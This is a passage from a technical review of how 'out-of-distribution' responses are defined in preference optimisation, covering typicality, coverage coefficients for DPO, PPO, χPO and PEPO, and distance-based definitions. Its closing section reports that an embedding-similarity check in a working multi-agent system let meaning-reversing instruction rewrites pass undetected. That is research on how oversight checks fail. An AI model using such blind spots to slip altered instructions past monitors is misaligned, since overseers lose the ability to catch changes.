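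In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected that this explained a puzzle about image models. A Glow model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generated anything that looked like a house number.

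They proposed to test for typicality instead. The entropy H of a distribution with density p is the average of −log p(y) over its draws, and a response is typical if its own value is close to that average:

|−log p(y) − H| ≤ ε.

For the Gaussian, the left side is half the difference between 1,000 and the squared distance from the origin. It is at most 44 for about 95% of draws but 500 at the origin, so any sensible ε excludes the origin.

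For neural networks, Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the training data and choose ε by resampling held-out data. Their test averages −log p over a batch of one or more items. It detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but its performance on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

An atypical response also may not be a bad one. Suppose the 1,000 numbers are the errors in a robot's movement, so the origin is the intended movement with no error. No sampled movement comes close to the intended one, but labellers might well prefer it to all the samples.

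### Replies to typicality

Typicality also depends on coordinates. For the alert tones, every amplitude is typical because the density of y is constant. If we measure the tones by power instead, the left side of the definition becomes |log(1/y) − 1|, and an ε of 0.9 excludes amplitudes below 0.15 and above 0.90. Le Lan and Dinh give a transformation that turns any positive density on a convex space into a uniform one, so every point is typical in the new coordinates.

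It is also unclear whether typical sets behave the same way outside simple cases as they do for the Gaussian. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the concept is hard to extend beyond cases such as independent components while keeping nearly all the probability in a thin shell. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that we need not judge a point by its distance from the origin rather than by some other feature. The choice of features, and of how finely to divide the space, remains subjective.

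Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that, apart from degenerate cases, any single number a test computes from a response has exactly the same distribution under some other response distribution as under the original one. The test does no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

In the 1,000-dimensional example, suppose a policy takes each draw from μ and rotates it to the same fixed direction, leaving its distance from the origin unchanged. The policy's responses all lie along one line, so it has lost nearly all of its variety. The density and typicality tests would still accept its responses exactly as often as draws from μ, because the Gaussian density depends only on distance from the origin. No test can rule out such failures without an assumption about which foreign distributions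 matter.

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that typicality explains the house numbers. That explanation requires the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images to include house numbers at high density, but Zhang and colleagues would expect none even in an infinite sample. They find it more plausible that the model is wrong and assigns density where there should be none. Le Lan and Dinh are less sure that the two kinds of image are completely separate, because any Gaussian noise in either would make their supports overlap.

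*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model could make such an error and still generate good images. Its example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main Gaussian is wide in two directions and thin in the third, while the second is wide in one direction and thin in two. The wide directions have a standard deviation of 1, the thin ones 0.0001, and the second Gaussian has a weight of 0.001. The density at the second Gaussian's centre is then ten times the density at the main Gaussian's centre, but the model generates from the second only once in 1,000 draws on average.

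Simple images may occupy thin regions of this kind. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of directions in which the model's density spreads out around an image, and call the image out-of-distribution if either this number or the density is low. Their method matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same models. Still, none of this work justifies defining out-of-distribution by density alone. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) repeats that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

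### Prompts that never repeat

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. If prompts are also continuous, such as sensor readings, no prompt occurs twice, so every response to a new prompt is unseen.

A deeper problem is that when every individual prompt has probability zero, the joint distribution of prompts and responses doesn't determine μ(y|x) at any particular prompt. Suppose x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a sampler draws the response uniformly between x and x + 1. At x = 0.5, it draws between 0.5 and 1.5. Now suppose a second sampler is identical except at exactly x = 0.5, where it draws between 5 and 6. Both samplers give the same joint distribution because the prompt 0.5 has probability zero, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Yet only the second sampler supports a response of 5.5 to this prompt.

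We could make the same change at every prompt in a finite test set. In general, the joint distribution determines the conditional distribution only up to a set of prompts with total probability zero. Calling a response out-of-distribution at a particular prompt therefore requires an assumption that connects that prompt to nearby prompts.

The usual assumption is that μ(·|x) changes continuously with x. With unlimited data, the neighbouring prompts then show that 5.5 is unsupported at 0.5. With finite data, this conclusion also requires a limit on how fast μ(·|x) can change. For example, 100 prompts between 0 and 1 are about 0.01 apart, and a continuous function can change completely within such a gap.

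The assumption can also be false at the prompts that matter most. Suppose x is the position of an obstacle relative to the middle of a car, and drivers steer right if it is slightly to the left and left if it is slightly to the right, so their responses jump at x = 0. We can instead ask whether the pair (x, y) lies in the support of the joint distribution, meaning that every small neighbourhood of the pair has positive probability. At x = 0, steering left and steering right both qualify, but driving straight doesn't. This definition needs no conditional distribution, but it too relies on a notion of nearby prompts.

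### Derivatives on the integers

Ma and colleagues avoid the problem with prompts by using one fixed prompt throughout. But they switch between finite and continuous responses without noting the change. For their Theorem 3, they put the responses in a one-dimensional space and take derivatives, while the accompanying simulation has 100 responses, numbered 0 to 99.

In the simulation, the model's probabilities follow a Gaussian curve centred at μ_p. Labellers prefer one response to another in proportion to a second Gaussian curve, centred at μ_q. Both curves have a standard deviation of 10. Ma and colleagues try three pairs of centres (45 and 55, 30 and 70, and 48 and 52) and draw the compared responses either uniformly from all 100 or from the model. They compute v(y), the net push DPO gives each logit, and compare it with v(y)π(y), which describes a balanced loss.

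According to the theorem, v has no peak or trough between μ_p and μ_q. If v has a peak or trough beyond μ_q, then v(y)π(y) has one closer to μ_p. A third part, as printed, requires a point to be both above μ_q and below μ_p, but the proof suggests that it concerns points below μ_p. With peaks at 30 and 70 and even sampling, Ma and colleagues' formula gives the strongest upward push at about response 80, while v(y)π(y) is highest at about 54. They conclude that DPO's updates are more biased when the data don't match the model.

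Using derivatives on integers barely affects the first part. As y moves from μ_p to μ_q, the model assigns it less probability and the labellers like it more, so v rises at every step. The only problem is that if the smooth curve peaks just beyond μ_q, the peak on the integers could be at μ_q itself.

A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out π_ref, as does the comparison of DPO with balanced losses, so the theorem describes DPO only with a uniform reference policy. When ordinary DPO starts from π_ref, the initial push depends only on the labellers, and with even sampling it is strongest at 70, where they want it.

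Even then, a peak at 80 doesn't indicate overshooting. With a uniform reference and β at 1, training should make the model's curve match the labellers' curve. To do this, the logit must rise by 8 at response 70 and by 12 at response 80, relative to response 50. Response 80 starts with such a low probability that its logit must rise further, even though response 70 ends up more probable.

The simulation also shows little about out-of-distribution responses. Ma and colleagues say that PPO makes much smaller updates for these responses than DPO does. But under even sampling, each of the 100 responses has a 1% chance of being drawn each time, so none is unsupported. Here, "out-of-distribution" can only mean improbable under the model.

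Two obstacles would remain even if the responses formed a line. One is that, without π_ref, the formula's predictions depend on the choice of coordinates. If a policy picks amplitudes uniformly, tones with amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.3 have equal densities in terms of amplitude, so the formula predicts that the first wins 50% of the time. In terms of power, their densities are 0.56 and 1.67, and the prediction falls to 25%.

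The assumption that the gradients of different logits are nearly orthogonal also fails for nearby responses in a continuous space. On a line, the responses 0.500 and 0.501 are different, but a smooth network treats them almost identically, so their gradients point in almost the same direction. Ma and colleagues leave the continuous case, and a clearer definition of "out-of-distribution" there, to future work.

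### What carries over

The DPO loss doesn't change under a change of coordinates because it uses the ratio of π_θ to π_ref at the same response. Switching from amplitude to power divides both densities by 2y, and the factor cancels. This is why *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), like Wills and colleagues, can use one formula for both probabilities and densities.

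Tabular policies, which have a free value for every response, don't carry over to continuous spaces. Suppose π_ref is uniform between 0 and 1 and the only comparison favours 0.3 over 0.7. A tabular policy could raise its density to a million at 0.3 and lower it to a millionth at 0.7, leaving it unchanged everywhere else. With β at 1, the DPO loss would fall to about 10^(−12), yet the policy would generate responses from the same distribution as before, because two single points have zero probability. For the loss to affect behaviour, the density must be smooth enough that a change at one response also affects its neighbours. A continuous policy therefore needs shared parameters, which complicated the finite results.

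Claims about support carry over to continuous spaces if they concern regions instead of single responses. We can ask whether a policy gives positive probability to any region that has zero probability under μ, and the answer doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. As in the finite case, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives zero probability to any region that has zero probability under π_ref.

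The same need not be true of a trained policy. Suppose the policy is uniform on an interval of length 1 whose position can change in training, π_ref covers 0 to 1, and the only comparison has 0.9 preferred to 0.1. Moving the interval to 0.2 to 1.2 brings the DPO loss to zero, but it also puts a fifth of the policy's probability on responses above 1, which π_ref never produces.

The finite definitions also work if we divide the space into bins and treat each bin as one response. Le Lan and Dinh note that invertible changes of coordinates don't affect the probabilities of regions, but that the choice of regions is then an explicit assumption. This choice can decide the answer. If we draw 50 amplitudes uniformly at random, the expected missing mass is 0.5% with 10 equal bins and 95% with 1,000. Density ratios don't need bins, but they need a second distribution for comparison. To use distances,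 we have to choose how to measure the difference between two responses.

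## Coverage: how far a policy moves from the data

Suppose a response makes up 1% of what the sampler produces, and labellers misjudged it. The mistake barely affects a policy that also gives this response 1% of the time, but it can ruin a policy that always gives it. The earlier data-based definitions of "out-of-distribution" classify the response the same way in both cases. Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets therefore measure how much more often the policy gives such responses than the sampler did.

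The density ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) measures how far the policy π moves from the data distribution μ on a single response. A coverage coefficient, which some papers call a concentrability coefficient, summarises these ratios for a whole policy or a set of policies.

### Largest and average ratios

The largest ratio is the maximum of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all responses and prompts. The average ratio is the mean over the policy's own responses, which for one prompt is

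Σ π(y|x)²/μ(y|x) = 1 + χ²(π ‖ μ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ μ(y|x)(π(y|x)/μ(y|x) − 1)². Both the largest and the average ratio equal 1 when the policy matches the sampler. The table compares four policies for a prompt with three responses.

| Policy | A | B | C | Largest ratio | Average ratio | KL from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as μ | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
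| Mostly B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 1.78 | 0.34 |
| More C | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.14 |
| Only C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.61 |

The measures can rank policies differently. "More C" is closer to the sampler than "Mostly B" by KL divergence, but its largest ratio is four times as high. Their average ratios are almost the same.

Coverage conditions differ in which ratio they bound and for which policies:

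- Global coverage bounds the largest ratio of every possible policy. Here the bound is 100, because a policy could always give C. In general, it is one divided by the smallest probability under μ.
- KL-ball coverage bounds the largest ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. If μ equals π_ref and the limit is 0.1, no policy can give C more than about 8% of the time, so the bound is 8. With a limit of 1, it is 36.
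- Single-policy coverage concerns one policy, usually the best one. If that is "Mostly B", the largest ratio is 2.4, and it doesn't matter how well the data cover a policy that always gives C.
- Averaged coverage uses the average ratio instead of the largest. It is 1.78 for "Mostly B", and 100 if it must hold for every policy.

These coefficients limit how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the mean squared error is e² on responses from μ, the average absolute error on responses from π is at most e times the square root of the average ratio. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on C and right on A and B, so that e² is 0.01. For "Only C", the average error is 1, which equals the bound. For "Mostly B", it is 0.01, well below the bound of 0.13. If the reward model were instead wrong by 0.19 on B alone, e² would still be about 0.01, but the average error for "Mostly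 B" would be close to the bound.

### Song and colleagues on DPO and PPO

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to separate DPO from methods such as PPO that sample from the policy during training. They assume that the data come from π_ref, that true rewards are bounded, and that DPO's implied reward is nearly correct on average over π_ref's responses:

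E[(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − r(x, y))²] ≤ ε,

where Z(x) is the optimal policy's normalising sum. If global coverage holds with constant C, they prove that the DPO policy's penalised objective is below the optimum by at most a multiple of C√ε. If global coverage fails, some policy that meets the accuracy condition has an objective of minus infinity. They prove a similar failure for IPO.

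The failure can occur with only three responses, two of which π_ref produces. Song and colleagues take the optimal policy, multiply the probabilities of those two responses by e^(−√ε/β), and give the remaining probability to the third. For example, let π_ref be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, let β be 1, and let 80% of labellers prefer the first response to the second. The optimal policy is then 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With ε at 0.01, the constructed policy is 0.724, 0.181 and 0.095. The implied rewards of the first two responses are each wrong by 0.1, and the third doesn't affect the average error because π_ref never produces it. But the KL divergence is infinite because it contains log(0.095/0). With β at 0.1, the third response would get 63% of the probability.

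These assumptions are weaker than those behind the counterexample by Xu and colleagues, which requires an infinite reward difference between the two responses being compared. Here the rewards are bounded and the implied rewards are almost right. The constructed policy predicts the labellers' choices exactly, because its two errors are equal and cancel when the responses are compared.

Both arguments depend on a response to which π_ref gives zero probability, but an ordinary language model gives every response some probability. The value of minus infinity also comes entirely from the KL penalty, since the average reward changes only a little and could even rise. If π_ref gave the third response a probability of one in a million, and its reward lay midway between the other two, the same policy would be only about 1 below the optimum. The upper bound would be of little use, because C would be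 a million and C√ε would be 100,000. The result also describes which policies meet the accuracy condition, not which ones training reaches.

For PPO-type methods, Song and colleagues also assume that learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. The exact solution of the penalised objective then has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2R′/β. The error bound therefore depends only on the coverage of policies within that divergence of π_ref, which is never worse than global coverage and may be much better.

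This separation depends heavily on the added assumption. Song and colleagues concede that PPO could fail in the same way if learned rewards were unbounded. They consider this unrealistic because developers often clip or normalise rewards, but see no natural equivalent for DPO's implied rewards.

The separation can also vanish when β is small. In the three-response table, if R′ is 1 and β is 0.1, the KL ball has a radius of 20. Even "Only C" has a divergence of 4.61, so the ball contains every policy, and KL-ball coverage is the same as global coverage.

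An appendix to the paper gives a construction that doesn't need an excluded response, and a version of it also affects PPO. Suppose all true rewards are zero, but the reward model gives a score of 2 to a response with a reference probability of 1 in 160,000. The model's mean squared error is only 0.000025. But with β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies this response's weight by e^20 and produces it 99.97% of the time. A DPO policy with the same implied rewards would be identical.

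Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is computed on the policy's own samples, which need no labels. They trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
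| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty lowered the KL divergence and raised the win rate for both models, although HyPO still did worse than PPO. The KL values also imply very large coverage coefficients. The average ratio is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so relative to π_ref it is at least about 10^30 for the larger DPO model and 10^21 for the HyPO model of the same size. Bounds proportional to coefficients this large may explain how methods differ, but they can't predict the actual error.

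### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They conclude that policies deteriorate at least partly because existing algorithms use the dataset badly, and not solely because it lacks the necessary information. No method can learn the reward of a response if the data contain no information about it, but a pessimistic method can avoid relying on that response.

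Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), is based on the objective

E[r(x, y)] − β(KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ½ χ²(π ‖ π_ref)).

Write w for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Setting the derivative of this objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives

r(x, y) = β(w + log w) + a constant for the prompt.

With the KL penalty alone, the right-hand side would be β log w plus a constant, so replacing log w with w + log w in the loss turns DPO into χPO.

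For rewards within a range of width R, the extra term lowers the KL penalty's cap on the ratio w from e^(R/β) to 1 + R/β. For the misjudged response with a reference probability of 1 in 160,000, the cap is 21, so the best policy gives that response about 0.01% of the time instead of 99.97%.

The χPO loss also distinguishes some policies that the DPO loss does not. Recall the prompt with four equally likely responses and one comparison, in which the labeller chose A over B:

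| A | B | C | D | DPO loss | χPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.022 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.073 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

Moving probability away from both compared responses now raises the loss, because it shrinks the difference between their values of w. This protection is incomplete, because if 80% of labellers prefer A to B, a policy can still match that rate exactly while giving both responses almost no probability. The guarantee depends on enough comparisons drawn from π_ref, which would eventually include C and D.

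Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy shrinks roughly as √(C/n), where C is that policy's average ratio and n is the number of comparisons. Guarantees for methods without pessimism usually depend on the worst-covered policy instead. In the three-response table, that policy has an average ratio of 100, compared with 1.78 for "Mostly B", so such a method would need about 56 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, other things being equal.

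They also show that adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO doesn't give this guarantee unless the set of available policies is convex, a condition that language models don't meet. Such a loss in effect penalises the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over π_ref's responses. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines a coverage condition for policies with a small forward divergence. But a small forward divergence does little to limit the probability a policy gives to responses that are rare under π_ref. For example, a policy could halve every probability under π_ref and give the other half to a response that π_ref excludes. The ratio π/π_ref would be infinite for that response, but the forward divergence would be only 0.69.

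χPO's guarantee has limits too. It assumes that the data come from π_ref and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For preferences in general, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee.

### Unknown samplers and new samples

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption that the data distribution μ is known. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain.

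PEPO splits the dataset into parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. To combine the policies, it adjusts for differences in scale, takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two policies give three responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, 0.45, 0.05, and no adjustment is needed, the combined policy gives them 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The third response gets little because the second policy gives it only 0.05, even though the first gives it 0.20.

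Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO, but only for tabular policies. Their bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it gives no useful numerical guarantee for long texts. Proving a similar guarantee for general policies with an unknown μ remains an open problem.

One comparison on UltraFeedback measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, while χPO won 70.7% and 82.8%. These results favour PEPO, but they don't show that better handling of coverage caused the difference, because PEPO combines several models, which might help for other reasons.

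Training can also improve coverage as it proceeds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of DPO that draws new pairs from the current policy in each round and has them labelled. Suppose the sampler in the three-response table starts with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the best policy has 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. At first, only 2% of pairs include C, and the largest ratio of the best policy's probability to the sampler's is 60. If the first round moves the policy to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, then 51% of the next pairs include C, and the largest ratio falls to 2.

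Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO makes learning much more efficient for policies that are linear in known features of the responses. Their coverage coefficient, C, is based on those features and never exceeds the largest ratio. In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the initial policy needs on the order of C/e² comparisons to estimate the policy's parameters to within e. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/e² and C log(R/e), where R limits the size of the parameters. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and e is 0.01, that is about 250,000 comparisons instead of 100 million, ignoring constants.

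The advantage requires accurate labels for every round, and the first batch must still be large enough to make up for the initial policy's poor coverage. In this setting, later policies also cannot produce a response that the initial policy excludes, because each one reweights the initial policy.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, obtain pessimism without new samples or a new penalty. They study training on stored responses that have reward scores instead of comparisons. The training rule compares each response's score with a baseline, such as the average score for its prompt. With that baseline, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy. Shifting the baseline by a constant makes the method pessimistic, so single-policy coverage is enough.

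### Absolute continuity

In a continuous space, density ratios require the policy π to be absolutely continuous with respect to μ, which means that every region with zero probability under μ also has zero probability under π. For finite sets, this means that the policy never gives an unsupported response. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this condition guarantees that the density ratio exists. In continuous spaces, the sums in the definitions of coverage become integrals.

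Like the DPO loss, the ratio doesn't depend on coordinates. Suppose μ picks the amplitude of an alert tone uniformly between 0 and 1, while π picks the power uniformly. At an amplitude of 0.8, the densities of μ and π are 1 and 1.6 in amplitude, and 0.625 and 1 in power. The ratio of π to μ is 1.6 either way. The largest ratio is 2 and the average ratio under π is 1.33 in both coordinates. The ratio at a single point is still arbitrary, so "largest" means the lowest bound that holds outside a set of probability zero.

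Responses with many parts, such as tokens or the steps of a robot's movement, are harder to cover. Chen and colleagues show that if the parts' ratios are independent and identically distributed, the average ratio for the whole response is the product of the parts' average ratios. An average ratio of 1.1 per step therefore gives an average of about 14,000 over 100 steps.

They also claim that if π can take a step that μ never takes, the distributions over whole responses become mutually singular, meaning that they share no probability. This is too strong, because if π takes that step in 10% of its responses, the other 90% may still overlap with those of μ. But absolute continuity does fail, which is enough to make the largest and average ratios infinite.

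### A small shift with an unbounded ratio

Two nearly identical distributions can have an unbounded density ratio, even with absolute continuity. Let μ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let π be the same Gaussian shifted to a mean of 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, and the chi-squared divergence is e^0.01 − 1, or about 0.01. But the density ratio π(y)/μ(y) is e^(0.1y − 0.005), which grows without bound as y increases.

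| y | Ratio π/μ | Probability that π exceeds y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2 × 10^(−23) |
| 100 | 21,900 | below 10^(−2000) |

The ratio grows without limit as y increases, so the largest ratio is infinite. But the policy almost never produces responses where the ratio is high, and the average ratio is only 1.01.

Song and colleagues remark that KL-ball coverage always holds, although the bound may be huge, because a finite KL divergence implies a finite largest ratio. That implication holds in the finite response spaces they assume, but the Gaussian example shows that it fails in continuous spaces. For a KL ball of any positive radius, a small enough shift of the Gaussian stays inside the ball, yet its density ratio to the original is unbounded.

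Limiting the range of responses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose μ is uniform between 0 and 1, and a policy puts 0.1% of its probability in an interval of length 10^(−9) and spreads the rest evenly. Its KL divergence from μ is 0.013, but its largest density ratio to μ is a million. We can raise the ratio without limit while keeping the divergence just as small by shortening the interval and putting less probability in it. If π_ref has a density and every policy is allowed, neither global coverage nor KL-ball coverage can hold.

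Song and colleagues' result for PPO can still be partly recovered, because the cap of e^(R/β) on the exact solution's ratios also holds in continuous spaces, with R equal to 2R′. The bound applies to both the learned and the optimal policy, as long as the true rewards have the same limits. The shifted Gaussian isn't a counterexample, because it is optimal only for a reward that rises without limit as y increases. But the bound may be very large when β is small, and a policy that PPO has only partly optimised need not satisfy it.

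The average ratio is often more useful in continuous spaces. For the shifted Gaussian, it guarantees that a reward model with a mean squared error of 0.01 under μ has an average absolute error of at most 0.1005 under π. But the average ratio can also be infinite. If π has mean 0 and variance 2 instead of 1, the ratio is infinite because π gives distant responses much more often than μ does, even though its KL divergence from μ is only 0.15.

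Small shifts also add up across dimensions. If a response consists of 1,000 independent numbers and the policy shifts the mean of each by 0.1, the KL divergence is 5 and the average ratio is about 22,000.

### The costs of using coverage

Coverage describes a policy, so it can't by itself classify a response as out-of-distribution. In the three-response table, C has a ratio of 1 under "Mostly B" and 100 under "Only C". A bad policy can also have good coverage, because coverage measures how well we can evaluate a policy from the data. Suppose a sampler asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 50% of the time, "Canberra" 49.9% of the time, and "Canberra." with a full stop 0.1% of the time. A policy that always answers "Sydney" has a largest ratio of 2, while one that always answers "Canberra." has a largest ratio of 1,000. The "Sydney" policy has better coverage, and the data provide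 plenty of evidence that its answer is wrong.

Developers also often don't know μ, and π_ref may be a poor substitute. In the earlier two-prompt example, response C to the second prompt has a probability of 0.20 under π_ref and zero under μ. A policy equal to π_ref has a KL penalty of zero and a ratio of 1 everywhere relative to π_ref, but its largest ratio relative to μ is infinite. PEPO can run without μ, but its guarantee still contains the best policy's average ratio under μ, so developers who don't know μ can't calculate it.

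We can estimate ratios from samples, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's responses from those in the dataset. But the most important ratios often belong to responses that the sampler rarely produces. If a sample misses C in the three-response table, we can't tell from it whether C's ratio is 100 or infinite.

Coverage also does not depend on how similar responses are. If the alert device's sampler picks amplitudes uniformly between 0 and 1, and its policy picks them uniformly between 0.01 and 1.01, then 1% of the policy's responses lie outside the sampler's range. The KL divergence, the average ratio and the largest ratio are then all infinite, although every amplitude the policy picks is within 0.01 of one the sampler could have picked.

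## Definitions by distance, and practice with images and robot actions

If people barely notice a change of 0.01 in a tone's amplitude, the data in the last example are almost as informative about the policy's tones as about the sampler's. A definition based on distance can account for this.

A definition by distance uses a distance d between responses, with radius ρ, and a distance between prompts, with radius δ. A response y to prompt x is out-of-distribution if it is farther than ρ from every response that the dataset contains for any prompt within δ of x. The definition applies to single responses, works for prompts that never repeat, and requires neither μ nor π_ref. When both radii are zero, it reduces to the unseen sense.

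### What a limit on the reward's slope buys

Distance matters only if nearby responses have similar rewards. Suppose that, for every prompt, the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ L d(y, y′).

A reward function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if the rewards of any two responses differ by at most L times the distance between them. If y lies within ρ of a seen response, its reward is then within Lρ of that response's reward.

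Let L be 10 for the alert tones, and suppose labellers choose an amplitude of 0.3 over 0.7 in 88% of comparisons. The reward at 0.3 is then 2 higher than at 0.7. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the rewards to 2 and 0.

| Amplitude | Distance to 0.3 | Distance to 0.7 | Possible rewards | Chance of beating 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 82% to 92% |
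| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 to 2 | 50% to 88% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2 to 2 | 12% to 88% |

If we can tolerate an error of 0.5 in the reward, ρ should be 0.5/10 = 0.05. The tone at 0.35 is then in-distribution and the other two are not. Distances depend on coordinates, just as densities do, but here we have a reason to prefer some coordinates to others, because the reward should change slowly in them.

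The weak point is L, because no finite dataset can show that it is at most 10. The comparison shows only that L is at least 2/0.4 = 5, and the reward could still jump between two tones in the dataset.

Using data from nearby prompts loosens the bound. Suppose labellers compared a and b at a prompt within δ of x, y lies within ρ of a, and the reward changes by at most L_x per unit of prompt distance. We then know the reward difference between y and b at x to within Lρ + 2L_xδ. The factor of 2 appears because the rewards of a and b can each change by up to L_xδ between the two prompts.

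A similar bound applies to a learned reward model. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) shows that a learned function's error at any point is at most its error at the nearest data point plus L_e times the distance, where L_e is the Lipschitz constant of the error. If the true reward has constant L and the learned one L̂, L_e can be as large as L + L̂, so both people's preferences and the reward model have to vary smoothly.

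### The data needed grow with dimension

With ρ at 0.05, ten evenly spaced amplitudes are enough to put every tone with an amplitude between 0 and 1 within ρ of the data. If a response consists of two such numbers, and distance is the larger of the two differences, the same coverage takes 100 responses. It takes 10 million responses for seven numbers, one for each joint of a robot arm, and 10^3072 for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that, in general, the largest gap in n well-placed points shrinks like n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving the radius therefore takes about 2^d times as much data.

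Covering a space with random draws takes more points than covering it with a grid. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample size sufficient to ensure, at a chosen confidence level, that every point in a distribution's support is within a given distance of at least one draw. For uniform draws, a radius of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 240 draws in one dimension, 14,000 in two and 4 trillion in seven.

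These numbers apply to covering the whole space. If the recorded movements of a seven-joint arm vary in only two ways, the relevant dimension is two. Also, a policy needs data only near the responses it gives.

In high dimensions, distance and typicality can classify the same response in opposite ways. In the earlier example, where responses consist of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers, draws almost never fall near the origin. With 10,000 seen responses, a new draw from the same sampler is usually about 41 from the nearest one, while the origin is only about 29 from its nearest. If ρ is 35, nearly every new draw is out-of-distribution by distance, but the origin is not. If the Lipschitz assumption holds, the data do limit the reward more tightly at the origin than at a typical new draw, although at such distances neither limit may be very useful.

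### "Safe" and "unsafe"

For text, the obvious distance is edit distance, the number of characters we must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose someone asks about a mushroom and the dataset contains the answer "It is safe to eat." Changing "safe" to "unsafe" takes two edits. "Yes, nothing in it is poisonous." means nearly the same as the original but is 14 characters longer, so it is at least 14 edits away. Any radius around the original that includes this paraphrase therefore also includes the answer with the opposite meaning.

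The Lipschitz bound is uninformative for the same reason. If the safe and unsafe answers differ in reward by 4, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 2 per edit. The bound then allows the paraphrase's reward to differ from the original's by 28 or more, far more than the difference between the safe and unsafe answers.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a related pattern in word overlap. Of the distinct words in an instruction and its reversal, about 72% appeared in both texts. For an instruction and a faithful rewrite, only about 6% did.

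Learned embeddings, which are supposed to do better, can also miss changes in meaning. A network turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. Frias tested a check, used in a working system of AI agents, that raised an alarm if a rewritten instruction had a similarity below 0.60 to the original. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.9608. The check raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning or the 15 that were faithful.

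A lower tolerance for difference wouldn't necessarily help. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a SONAR embedding similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless change also accepts the negation.

The result depends on the model. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. In that comparison, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time, while the embedding used in the audited system was near chance. These tests are small, with ten text pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, and a single author labelled them. But they show that "far from the data" can mean different things under two embeddings of the same texts.

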